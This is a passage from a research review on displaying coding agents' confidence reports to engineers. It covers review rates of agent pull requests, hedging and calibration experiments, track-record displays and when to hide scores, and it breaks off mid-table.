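Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define review. Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though someone may have read and approved it silently. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, agents' work was about as likely as people's to lack visible human review, so the 84% may reflect the habits of particular projects more than special trust in agents. Gao and colleagues excluded comments by whoever submitted the code, though a person who submits an agent's patch under her own name may have tested it thoroughly first.

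Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. Among human-written pull requests, 21.5% had no independent reviewer. Agents' pull requests have a higher rate of independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but a lower rate if she counts as the author. For delegation, her own check matters most, and it often leaves no record.

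The fall in unreviewed pull requests seems to conflict with the habituation that Yu and colleagues describe. Both could be true if more pull requests get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a pattern like this in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of the pull requests with signs of it. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted code and to 46% on other code.

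Workload may explain the decline in comments, since regular contributors were typically submitting almost three times as much code as in early 2024. More recent review rates are also uncertain. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), a tracker with a much smaller sample, found that 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests that were merged in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer.

### Products that express doubt

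Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue in *Keeping Agents Honest* that a cue such as "I'm not sure…" motivates people to verify an agent's answer. They studied verification in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. Verification improved users' experience. People who verified answers using the agent's own explanation reported less trust and reliance than those who checked its sources, but they found the process smoother. Expertise helped people verify efficiently and avoid over-reliance.

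These findings suggest that an engineer's opinion of an agent may depend on how she checks it as well as on what she finds. Losing trust after reading an explanation could be useful if the explanation exposed a mistake, but harmful if it was just badly written. A study would have to compare people's trust with whether the answers were right to tell which had happened. The findings also come from people using agents as part of a "user journey", which may differ from an engineer's decision about a long piece of delegated work.

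At least one workplace product displays the agent's own confidence. During a session, Cognition's coding agent Devin shows ratings of how likely it is to succeed, according to the software directory Indexator. It also scores tasks from the issue trackers Linear and Jira. There appears to be no public data, from Cognition or independent researchers, on how often Devin succeeds at each rating or whether people check highly rated work less.

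The available figures are aggregates. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* counts a session that produced pull requests as productive if someone merged at least one of them. *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, Cognition's own account reposted by its partner WWT, reports that Devin's merge rate doubled.

Even merge rates for each rating could mislead. A user who sees a high rating may merge the patch because of it, which would make the rating look accurate even if the code was no better. Users may also never start tasks that Devin rates poorly.

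### A log of reports, decisions, checks and outcomes

Approval records can't show how users respond to stated confidence, because different behaviour can produce the same approval rate. Suppose two teams each delegate 200 tasks, and checking a task always reveals any failure. The agent reports 90% confidence on half of the tasks and 60% on the rest. One team checks less after a report of 90%, while the other ignores the reports and checks at random. Both teams could still approve the same number of tasks.

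| | Team that follows the reports | Team that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks checked after a report of 90% | 20 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Tasks checked after a report of 60% | 70 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| All tasks accepted unchecked | 55% | 55% |
| Missed failures if the agent succeeds on 80% and 40% of the two groups | 34 | 44 |
| Missed failures if it succeeds on 60% of both | 44 | 44 |

The two teams would have identical approval records, even though following the reports prevents ten missed failures if they are informative and none otherwise. A useful log therefore has to link each report to what the user did and how the work turned out.

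| Entry for each task | What to record |
|---|---|
| Report | The agent's exact words or number, when it gave them, its version, and whether the user saw them |
| Decision | Whether the user did the task, delegated it, stopped the agent partway, or accepted or rejected the result |
| Check | What the user tested or read, how long it took, and whether the task was part of a random sample |
| Outcome | Whether the work succeeded, how anyone knows, and any faults that appeared later |

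A log of an agent's work has to record more than whether someone merged it, because merged work can still need a fix later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracks agents' merged pull requests for such fixes. The log also has to include outcomes for a random sample of unchecked tasks, since a record of checked work alone would be biased.

Few teams are likely to have such a log, because only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues recorded or audited agents' actions. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), no earlier study had examined how developers decide on a coding agent's permission requests as they arise.

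A log alone would not show whether the agent's stated confidence affects which patches engineers check. An engineer may check a patch because it looks difficult, and the agent may report low confidence for the same reason. To isolate the effect of the report, a team could show it on a random half of tasks and record it but keep it hidden on the rest. If engineers checked 50% of high-confidence patches when the report was hidden, the team would need about 390 high-confidence tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 40% when it was shown. An engineer who delegates ten such tasks a week would need a year and a half, but a team of ten could finish in about eight weeks.

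## How should a confidence report be worded, corrected and displayed?

A confidence report is useful to an engineer only if she reads it as intended and it leads her to the right action. Experiments show that wording changes how much people rely on an AI, but the evidence that it helps them tell the AI's good work from its bad is weaker. A display can help more by adding information that the agent's statement lacks, such as how often similar reports proved correct.

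### Numbers, words and categories

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) cites research showing that people often find words more natural, but that numbers are more precise and less ambiguous. The ambiguity of words can change a decision. If an agent says that a patch will "probably" work, one engineer may take this to mean 60% and another 85%. With the figures from the login example, the first would test the patch and the second would ship it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people also differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean.

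A fixed vocabulary helps readers interpret confidence reports consistently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five terms that people interpret consistently enough for standard scales in medicine and intelligence work: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Language models interpret such terms much as people do, but their interpretations depend more than people's on whether they already rate the statement as true. It is therefore safer for software to choose the term from a corrected probability than to let the agent choose it.

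Asking a model for a number instead of a phrase doesn't necessarily make its confidence reports worse. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* trained an open model to express doubt in numbers or in words, and the numerical version matched the model's underlying uncertainty roughly as well as the verbal versions did.

Categories such as "high" and "low" are quick to read, but they work only if their boundaries fall where the decision changes. If "high confidence" starts at 70%, the label covers some patches that the engineer should test and others that she should ship. Boundaries at 40% and 80% would suit her, but a team with different trade-offs would need different ones, whereas both could use the same percentage.

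### What "I'm not sure" does

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions. Everyone could look things up. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a personal hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and for others with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but".

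| | No hedges | Personal hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Personal hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects, but the two wordings did not differ significantly on either measure. Personal hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives a company a commercial reason to avoid them.

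However, the gap in agreement between plain and hedged answers was larger with impersonal hedges. People in that group agreed with 84.7% of the AI's plain answers and 70.9% of its hedged ones, compared with 79.5% and 73.4% in the group with personal hedges. Impersonal hedges may have made the plain answers look safer, while personal ones may have made people a little more careful throughout. If so, an agent that hedges some of its work could increase trust in the rest.

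Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. They could still help because the AI was wrong half the time and people did better with other sources. A personal hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. On those figures, random personal hedges would help overall only if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time, and impersonal ones only if it were right less than about 57% of the time. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they show why the result may not carry over to a more accurate AI.

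The answers came from Microsoft's search chatbot in July 2023, and people have had much more experience with AI since then. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) adapted the design for 192 people, using answers from GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model. It replaced the hedges with uncertainty scores for the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or individual words.

| | No scores | Whole answer | Each step | Individual words |
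|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Final answer was right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the scores significantly changed accuracy. Scores for individual words raised agreement. Scores for each step led people to check less. They clicked on the AI's links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. People may have treated the step-by-step scores as a check in themselves. An engineer could likewise check less when an agent rates each step of a long task.

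Villavicencio and colleagues obtained and displayed each kind of score differently, so the amount of detail may not explain all the differences in their results. They also didn't test hedges, so we can't tell from their experiment whether "I'm not sure" still has the effect it had in 2023.

### The same phrase from different agents

The effect of a phrase also depends on who uses it and how they usually talk. In Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' *REL-A.I.* (2024), people played a trivia game with several AI agents. They saw only the start of each agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's…", and decided whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. They earned points for relying on a right answer and lost points for relying on a wrong one. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

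In one experiment, one agent mixed moderately confident phrases with very confident ones, and another mixed the same moderate phrases with doubtful ones. People relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the agent that otherwise sounded doubtful. They apparently judged a phrase like "I'm pretty sure" against how confident the agent usually sounded.

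People also rated the doubtful agent as less competent, at 2.45 out of 5 compared with 3.35 for the confident one, and only 40% were willing to work with it again, compared with 74%. This resembles people's long-standing preference for confident human advisers.

People also relied on moderately confident phrases more often for college mathematics (58.5% of the time) than for law (49.6%). Friendly openings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by an average of only 1.7 points, though people who came to see the friendlier agent as more competent relied on it considerably more.

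Zhou and colleagues took their phrases from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are long out of date, but the problem would arise with any agent whose tone changes between versions. An engineer who has learned what "I think this is fixed" means from one version may misread it from the next. A count of past successes doesn't depend on an agent's tone in the same way, although the experiments didn't test counts.

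### What a fluent explanation hides

A model's wording can also fail to convey the confidence in its internal signals. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities they gave to different outputs, separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people's estimates.

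In a second experiment, readers were more confident after "I am sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", and least confident after "I am not sure". They were also more confident after long explanations than short ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence. A long explanation at the end of an agent's work could therefore reassure an engineer without helping her judge the work.

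Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This only simulates a matched display, because no participant used an AI whose wording always matched. The work by Zhou and colleagues suggests that people using such an AI might read the phrases differently.

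Matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate, and few of them knew the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they followed the AI 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. The engineer is better placed to act on a doubtful answer, because she can test the patch or write her own.

Kaddour and colleagues tested coding agents whose own confidence estimates barely separated patches that worked from those that failed, so better wording would have helped little.

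### Chance and lack of knowledge

An agent can be unsure because the outcome is partly random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it lacks information (epistemic uncertainty). A coding agent faces the first when a test fails intermittently and the second when a configuration file is missing.

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether the source of an AI's uncertainty affects how people use its estimates. In each of two experiments, 80 people estimated house prices, saw an AI's price range, and revised their estimates. In the first, the researchers told half the participants that the range reflected natural variation in prices, and the other half that it reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge. People gave less weight to wider ranges, but the stated cause made no significant difference. There was weak evidence that they reacted more strongly to wide ranges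 when told the cause was a lack of knowledge (p = 0.08).

In the second experiment, half of the participants also saw a separate rating for each cause, from "very low" to "very high". They gave the advice an average weight of 0.45, which was not significantly different from the 0.48 given by those who saw only the range. But they rejected the advice outright more often when either kind of uncertainty was high, though the result for lack of knowledge narrowly missed significance. This finding was exploratory, and more rejection is an improvement only if people reject the right advice.

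The distinction may be more useful for deciding what to do next. If an agent reports that it couldn't find the configuration file, the engineer can supply the file and rerun the agent. If the test fails at random, she can run it several times. Participants in the house-price experiments had no such options, so the results aren't evidence against displaying what is missing.

### Warnings, records and consequences

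A display can include a general warning, a corrected confidence figure, the agent's track record or an instruction to verify the work. A general warning lowers reliance on all of the agent's work, while a corrected figure or a track record can help users tell which work to rely on.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three additions to GPT-4o's advice on 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice and answered again. The advice was as likely to be bad as good. One group saw a reminder to verify the information, another saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third received the reasoning without the final answer. A control group saw the advice unchanged.

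Bo and colleagues divided how often people took helpful advice by how often they took harmful advice. A ratio of 1 means people couldn't tell helpful advice from harmful advice. Only the reminder raised this ratio significantly, and only on the logic questions. The evidence for this effect is weak, since the p-value was 0.04 and the researchers didn't adjust for the many comparisons they made. No addition significantly improved accuracy on either task.

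In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting made people less likely to follow bad advice on the logic questions, whereas Villavicencio and colleagues found that a similar display increased agreement. Bo's participants had already committed to their own answer, which may have given them a reason to look for faults. Withholding the final answer also reduced reliance on bad advice in both tasks, but people took longer and, in the bean task, ignored more good advice.

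Participants saw the reminder on only four questions. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore an unchanging reminder, just as hospital staff can stop responding to frequent alarms. An engineer who sees the same sentence under every patch would soon have little reason to read it.

In the experiments described earlier, accurate confidence helped people more than a warning about inaccurate confidence did. Showing people a model's record on similar cases did not improve their accuracy. Correcting an agent's stated confidence is therefore better than warning that the agent exaggerates, but neither a corrected number nor a record guarantees better decisions.

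People may also need a reason to act on what they see. *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula and colleagues, 2026) treats the display as one part of a repeated game, in which a user either accepts a recommendation or gives something up to verify it. In its pilot with 180 people, the interface gave feedback on each item and scored users on their choices. According to a summary in *The Confidence Game*, people verified more and blindly accepted wrong recommendations about half as often.

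This effect is larger than most wording changes produced. But it combines the effects of the feedback and the scoring, and either might explain most of it. More checking is also not always better, because checking good work takes effort without improving it.

The login example shows how such a score could work. If a successful patch is worth 100 to the employer but only 70 to the worker, she stops testing once the chance of success, *p*, reaches 0.5. If she also loses 30 for each untested patch that fails, shipping without testing is worth 100*p* − 40 to her and testing is worth 50*p*. These are equal at *p* = 0.8, so her threshold now matches the employer's. The penalty works only if someone eventually discovers the failures, and it won't help her choose well if the displayed probability is wrong.

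### Should a display exaggerate on purpose?

If people give an AI's advice too little weight, exaggerating its confidence might correct this. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this idea on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a single sliding scale, saw the AI's response on the same scale, and could then revise their own. The "AI" response was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated.

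The researchers used data from earlier participants to predict when people change their minds and by how much. They then searched for the distortion of the AI's confidence that would lead to the best final answers. The distortion they found moved the AI's stated confidence closer to certainty without changing which answer it favoured. In an example from *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an account by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, a stated confidence of 70% became 80%.

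Final accuracy improved by about 2 to 6 percentage points across the tasks. In a repeat of two of the tasks with people in Britain, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. According to Stanford HAI, people tended to ignore advice at 60% to 70% confidence and act on it at 80% to 90%. They therefore rejected some advice that was better than their own judgement.

This is a serious argument for fitting a display to its readers. An accurate probability can still mislead people, and an employer cares whether the final decision is right. If engineers consistently treated a 70% chance as a coin toss, they would waste good work unless the display accounted for this.

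However, Li, Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that overstating an AI's confidence by ten points made its advice less helpful. The size of the AI's advantage over people may explain the difference. Their AI was right 70% of the time, compared with 65% for people, while the advice Vodrahalli and colleagues used was right 78% to 90% of the time, compared with 64% to 73% for people. Pushing people towards an adviser's answer helps only if the adviser is usually right when the two disagree.

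Suppose a person is right on 65% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 80%, with independent errors. The AI is then right in 68% of their disagreements, and persuading the person to switch to its answer in ten more of them adds nearly four right answers. If the task changes and the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, it is right in only 35% of disagreements, and the same persuasion loses three right answers. The coding agents Kaddour and colleagues tested solved between 22% and 35% of their tasks, so exaggerating such an agent's confidence would lead an engineer who can write the fix herself to make worse decisions.

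Exaggerated confidence also misleads people who would have used the true figure well. An engineer who sees 80% when the true figure is 70% may ship a patch untested, for an average gain of 60 instead of the 65 that testing would have yielded. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

The benefit may not last, either. The researchers gave participants no feedback on individual questions and assumed that people's responses stay the same over time. When Li and Steyvers gave people immediate results, most learned to correct for an AI's overconfidence within 50 trials. Once users discount the exaggeration, a designer has to exaggerate more to keep the effect, the same futile escalation as in Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk.

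A display can account for people's biases without showing a false figure. If engineers ignore an accurate 70%, the display can still show 70% and add what it implies for the decision, such as "worth testing".

### An example display

Suppose an agent has finished a patch and the engineer sees this message, based on invented data:

> The agent says 90%. Of 40 similar tasks it rated this way, 19 succeeded. Check before use.

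The wording "The agent says 90%" makes clear that the figure is the agent's own estimate, not a measured success rate. The report also includes a description of which past tasks the agent's record covers. But the report may pull the engineer's own estimate upwards, or make the agent look so unreliable that she rejects good patches.

The record replaces the agent's claim with evidence. It counts only tasks with a similar rating, perhaps 85% to 95%, because the agent's overall success rate would ignore whatever information the rating holds. It also gives the number of tasks, to show how much evidence there is. A record of 19 successes in 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 33% to 63%. Testing a finished patch is better than starting again once the rate is above 20%, and it stops being worthwhile at 80%. The whole range lies between those thresholds, so the advice to check is sound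 despite the small sample. Before the work began, the same record would have left it unclear whether to delegate, because the threshold for delegating is 40%, which falls inside the range.

The weakest part of the message is the word "similar", because it can group tasks with very different success rates. The 40 tasks might be 20 one-line fixes, of which 17 succeeded, and 20 larger changes, of which two succeeded. The engineer should then ship a one-line fix untested and write a larger change herself, so "check before use" would be the wrong advice for both. The record also has to come from the current version of the agent, and someone has to have checked the outcomes of either all the tasks or a random sample of them.

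"Check before use" turns the probability into an action, so the engineer doesn't have to do the arithmetic. The right action depends on her costs, so a team that loses more from a failure should see the same record with a stricter rule for when to check.

| Part of the message | What to compare it with | Direct evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's 90% | The same message without it | People follow stated confidence, but no study here tested it beside a record that contradicts it |
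| 19 of 40 similar tasks | "Estimated chance of success: 48%", and the agent's record on all tasks | A similar count made reliance more selective in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, without improving accuracy |
| "Check before use" | The record alone, and the instruction alone | A general reminder helped on one of two tasks in the experiment by Bo and colleagues |

None of these studies tested the three parts together, or any of them on long delegated work. An experiment should also include a group that sees no message, and some patches whose message reports a good record, such as "38 succeeded. Ready to use." Otherwise, a message that made people check everything would look like a success.

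The costs in the login example could be used to score the results. If a finished patch has a 19 in 40 chance of success, testing it is worth about 64 on average and shipping it untested is worth 47.5, so skipping the test loses about 16. If the chance is 38 in 40, testing is worth 87.5 and shipping 95, so a needless test loses 7.5. Adding up these losses for each display would rank the displays by how well people decide rather than by how much people trust the agent.

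The experiment should last several weeks, because people may stop noticing the instruction once it becomes routine. Under the correction used earlier, which turns 90% into 47%, a finished patch is worth testing at any stated confidence from 41% to 99%, so the engineer would see "Check before use" under almost everything the agent produced. One version of the message could name the check, such as "Try logging in with an expired password", to see whether people keep following a specific instruction after they have stopped noticing a general one.

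## When should the report be hidden?

An agent's stated confidence may do the engineer more harm than good, even when it is shown beside a corrected figure and a track record. A team can hide it from her in four ways.

| Choice | What the engineer sees | What the report is still used for |
|---|---|---|
| Never show it | The finished work | Nothing, except as an entry in a log |
| Show it after she has judged | The work first, then the report | Giving her a reason to reconsider |
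| Use it for routing only | Whatever work the software sends her | Deciding which tasks she does or checks |
| Show only a corrected figure | "48%" instead of "90%" | Calculating that figure |

*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for choosing what to show. For each kind of case, the value of the information is how much it reduces the rate at which people make mistakes. If there is a limit on how much to show, the best policy is to show the information where this value is highest, and never where it is negative. The value also depends on the reader, since even an accurate report has no value to someone who would have made the same choice without it.

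The value of showing the report is hard to measure because nobody can watch the same person make the same decision both with and without it. A team has to estimate the value by comparing different people. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that a policy based on poor estimates can do worse than never showing the report.

### What hiding costs when the AI is calibrated

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) measured what people gain from seeing an AI's confidence. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they learned the right answer after each judgement. GPT-4o, without web access, gave each statement a probability *x* of being true. The researchers had recalibrated these probabilities against the known answers.

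*V*(*x*) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see *x*. An AI deciding alone would answer "true" when *x* is above 50% and "false" when it is below, so it would be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Where *V*(*x*) is lower than that, people do worse than the AI, so it is better to let the AI decide.

The shape of *V* also determines what to show people. Suppose the AI rates half of a set of statements at 24% and half at 81%. People who see these ratings are right about 73% of the time on the first half and 79% on the second, or 76% on average. If they knew only that about half of the statements were true, they would be right about 63% of the time. Showing the ratings helps because *V* is convex, meaning that it sags in the middle.

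If the curve bulged upwards instead, hiding the difference would help. This could happen if people stopped making an effort whenever the AI seemed sure. Agarwal and colleagues cite a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments cut recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and a less precise AI led to more accurate decisions.

In the first stage, 1,501 people made 45,030 judgements and always saw *x*. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI was right 73.3% of the time. The AI was more accurate when *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and the people were more accurate in between. When *x* was 0.5, for example, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI could only have guessed. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when *x* was 1 than when it was 0.5.

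Agarwal and colleagues used this curve to predict how accurate five policies would be. They assumed that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, whatever the wording or the range of cases behind it. They then tested the policies on 2,000 new people.

| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see *x* | 75.1% | 74.9% |
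| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing *x* | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see *x* | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without seeing *x* | 67.3% | 68.9% |

(People who didn't see *x* still knew the average share of true statements among those they were judging.)

When people decided everything, hiding the AI's assessment lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, hiding its assessment of the others lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit of the AI's confidence therefore came from using it to decide who should judge each statement. In the cases left to people, *x* was close enough to the middle that it added little to what they could find out for themselves.

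Participants gave too much weight to their own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting how participants weighed the AI's assessment would have added only 0.1. They note that an earlier study found the reverse among radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight, so a policy that suits amateurs may not suit experts.

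The same curve gives an estimate of what would happen with a better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly by itself. With the best division of work, people would still judge 13.9% of the statements, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people saw every assessment and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as participants in 2024 responded to GPT-4o's. Sol's accuracy is probably higher than measured, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers reviewed came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

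### Why this doesn't justify showing raw reports

The numbers that helped people in this experiment were calibrated, unlike most agents' raw reports. The helpful numbers also varied widely, from near 0% to near 100%. Corrected reports from an agent such as GPT-5.2-Codex would mostly stay close to its base rate, so an engineer would learn little from seeing them.

Completing a task also differs from classifying a statement. An AI that gives a statement a 10% chance of being true can answer "false" and be right 90% of the time, but a patch with a 10% chance of success will probably fail. Software can therefore accept a coding agent's work without human review only when the probability of success is high. With the costs in the login example, it could ship patches with a corrected probability above 80% and send the rest to the engineer for testing.

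Routing work by a corrected confidence score can help even when none of it is reliable enough to ship unchecked. In the earlier example, the engineer's best option was to test Agent D's most confident patches. Software could use the agent's record to send those patches for testing without showing her any score.

### Showing advice after the person has judged

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tested whether an AI's advice should depend on whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. They had 289 people predict incomes from census records with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Each person first made 20 predictions alone. The researchers turned these into a set of rules, which the person could edit, and used the rules to estimate the person's chance of being right on each new case. They compared this estimate with the AI's calibrated confidence.

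| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and confidence every time | 72.0% |
| The AI's answer, with both estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer immediately if it was the better judge, otherwise after they had answered | 76.7% |
| The AI's answer only if it was the better judge, with an explanation every time | 75.4% |

Only the policy that delayed the AI's answer did significantly better than always showing the AI's confidence. Completely hiding the answer made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong, but it also deprived them of correct advice. In cases where the person was the better judge and the AI was right, people who never saw its answer did significantly worse than those who saw it later.

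The experiment doesn't show that asking people to judge first would always help. All three new policies used the estimate of the person's own skill, but people who saw only the AI's confidence didn't have that estimate. No group answered first on every case, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the estimate.

Other experiments suggest why timing matters. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved their estimates about halfway towards an AI's on average, whether or not this made them more accurate. They moved further under time pressure.

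Early advice can also hide people's doubts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% with it. Offering money for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7%. An engineer who has read a patch but not tested it often can't tell whether it works, and seeing "90%" first may keep her from realising that she can't tell.

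Before she opens the agent's report, she can read the patch, write down how likely she thinks it is to work and decide which tests it needs. This takes a few minutes and records her opinion before the report influences it. She can't write every fix herself before looking at the agent's, because that would defeat the purpose of delegating.

### When people fear ignoring a recommendation

People may follow an AI because disagreeing with it is personally risky. A doctor who skips a test that an algorithm recommended may face harsher criticism if the patient turns out to be ill. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra penalty for a person who goes against the algorithm's advice and is wrong.

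In the login example, the engineer ships a patch untested only if its chance of failure is below 20%. That limit is 10/(10 + 40), because she loses 10 on a needless test and 40 more by shipping a faulty patch untested than by testing it. Suppose the agent says "check this", and she expects blame equal to a further loss of 50 if she ignores the advice and the patch fails. Her limit then falls to 10/(10 + 40 + 50), or 10%.

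If the agent says "ready to ship", she may instead fear criticism for wasting time. If that criticism adds 10 to her loss from a needless test, she will ship whenever the chance of failure is below 20/60, or 33%. In both cases she follows the agent more than the evidence justifies, and her employer loses the benefit of what she knows.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this effect can make any recommendation worse than none. One remedy is to hide the score when it is close to the point where the decision changes. A score in that range is weak evidence about which choice is better, so hiding it loses little information and frees the person to use her own judgement. The argument is theoretical, and it assumes that hiding the score doesn't bring blame of its own. Someone who doesn't fear blame would do no better with less information, and often worse.

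It is unclear how common this fear is. *Man and machine* (2026), which examines AI and judges' decisions, says that judges often override algorithmic recommendations. In the first randomised trial, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and showing them the recommendations had no detectable effect. Participants in the fact-checking experiment faced no blame and followed the AI too little. But that experiment also suggests that hiding middling scores does the least harm, since showing them added almost nothing once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about.

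Hiding the report can also mislead people if they don't know why it is hidden. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that real systems may withhold advice because the model is uncertain, because the task is difficult or because of who the user is. An engineer who finds no confidence figure beside a patch might take this as a warning or as a sign that all is well, so the team should tell her in advance when the figure will be hidden and why.

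### When a model doubts the wrong work

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows why an uncertainty signal needs good discrimination. In the paper's puzzle task, a person describes pieces for an AI to place but can't see the AI's board. For the study, 210 people read recorded exchanges from the task and decided whether to accept the AI's moves. The AI, GPT-4.1, had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

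One group saw the model's original messages. Three other groups also saw a precise description of the piece it had placed. For one of these, the researchers added doubt to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For another, they added doubt wherever the model's stated beliefs about the pieces were most uncertain. The last column below combines the first two, counting a decision as right if the person accepted a right move or didn't accept a wrong one.

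| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| With a description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| With a description, and doubt on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| With a description, and doubt based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

When only wrong moves came with expressions of doubt, people judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. But no real system could do this, because it would have to know which moves were wrong. When moves were marked as doubtful based on the model's own uncertainty, 69% of the marked moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the marks were little better than random. People's acceptance of right moves dropped from 87% to 49% when those moves were marked. Their acceptance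 of wrong moves rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, when those moves were left unmarked.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such signals can do more harm than good. The warning is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't establish it. With about 42 people in each group, those who saw the model's own doubts did worse than those who saw only the description, though not statistically significantly. They did significantly worse than people who saw well-placed doubts.

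On these moves, the model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested did little better when judging finished patches. An engineer who saw such an agent's doubts might likewise reject good patches and be less careful with bad ones. The precise description helped without any statement of confidence, so it may help to tell her what the agent changed and tested even when its confidence is hidden.

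### What a corrected figure hides

Replacing "90%" with "48%" removes a number that might pull the engineer's estimate upwards. It needn't remove any information, because a logistic correction with a positive slope gives a different result for each stated confidence, so anyone who knows the formula can recover the original. The raw number is useful to the engineer only if she has reason to correct it differently.

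She may have such a reason, because a stated confidence can be calibrated on average and still be wrong given what she knows. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that perfectly calibrated confidence can lead to poor decisions if people simply accept work more readily as the AI's confidence or their own rises. For example, half of an agent's patches might affect an old module that the engineer knows to be fragile.

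| Corrected figure | Success in the fragile module | Success elsewhere | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
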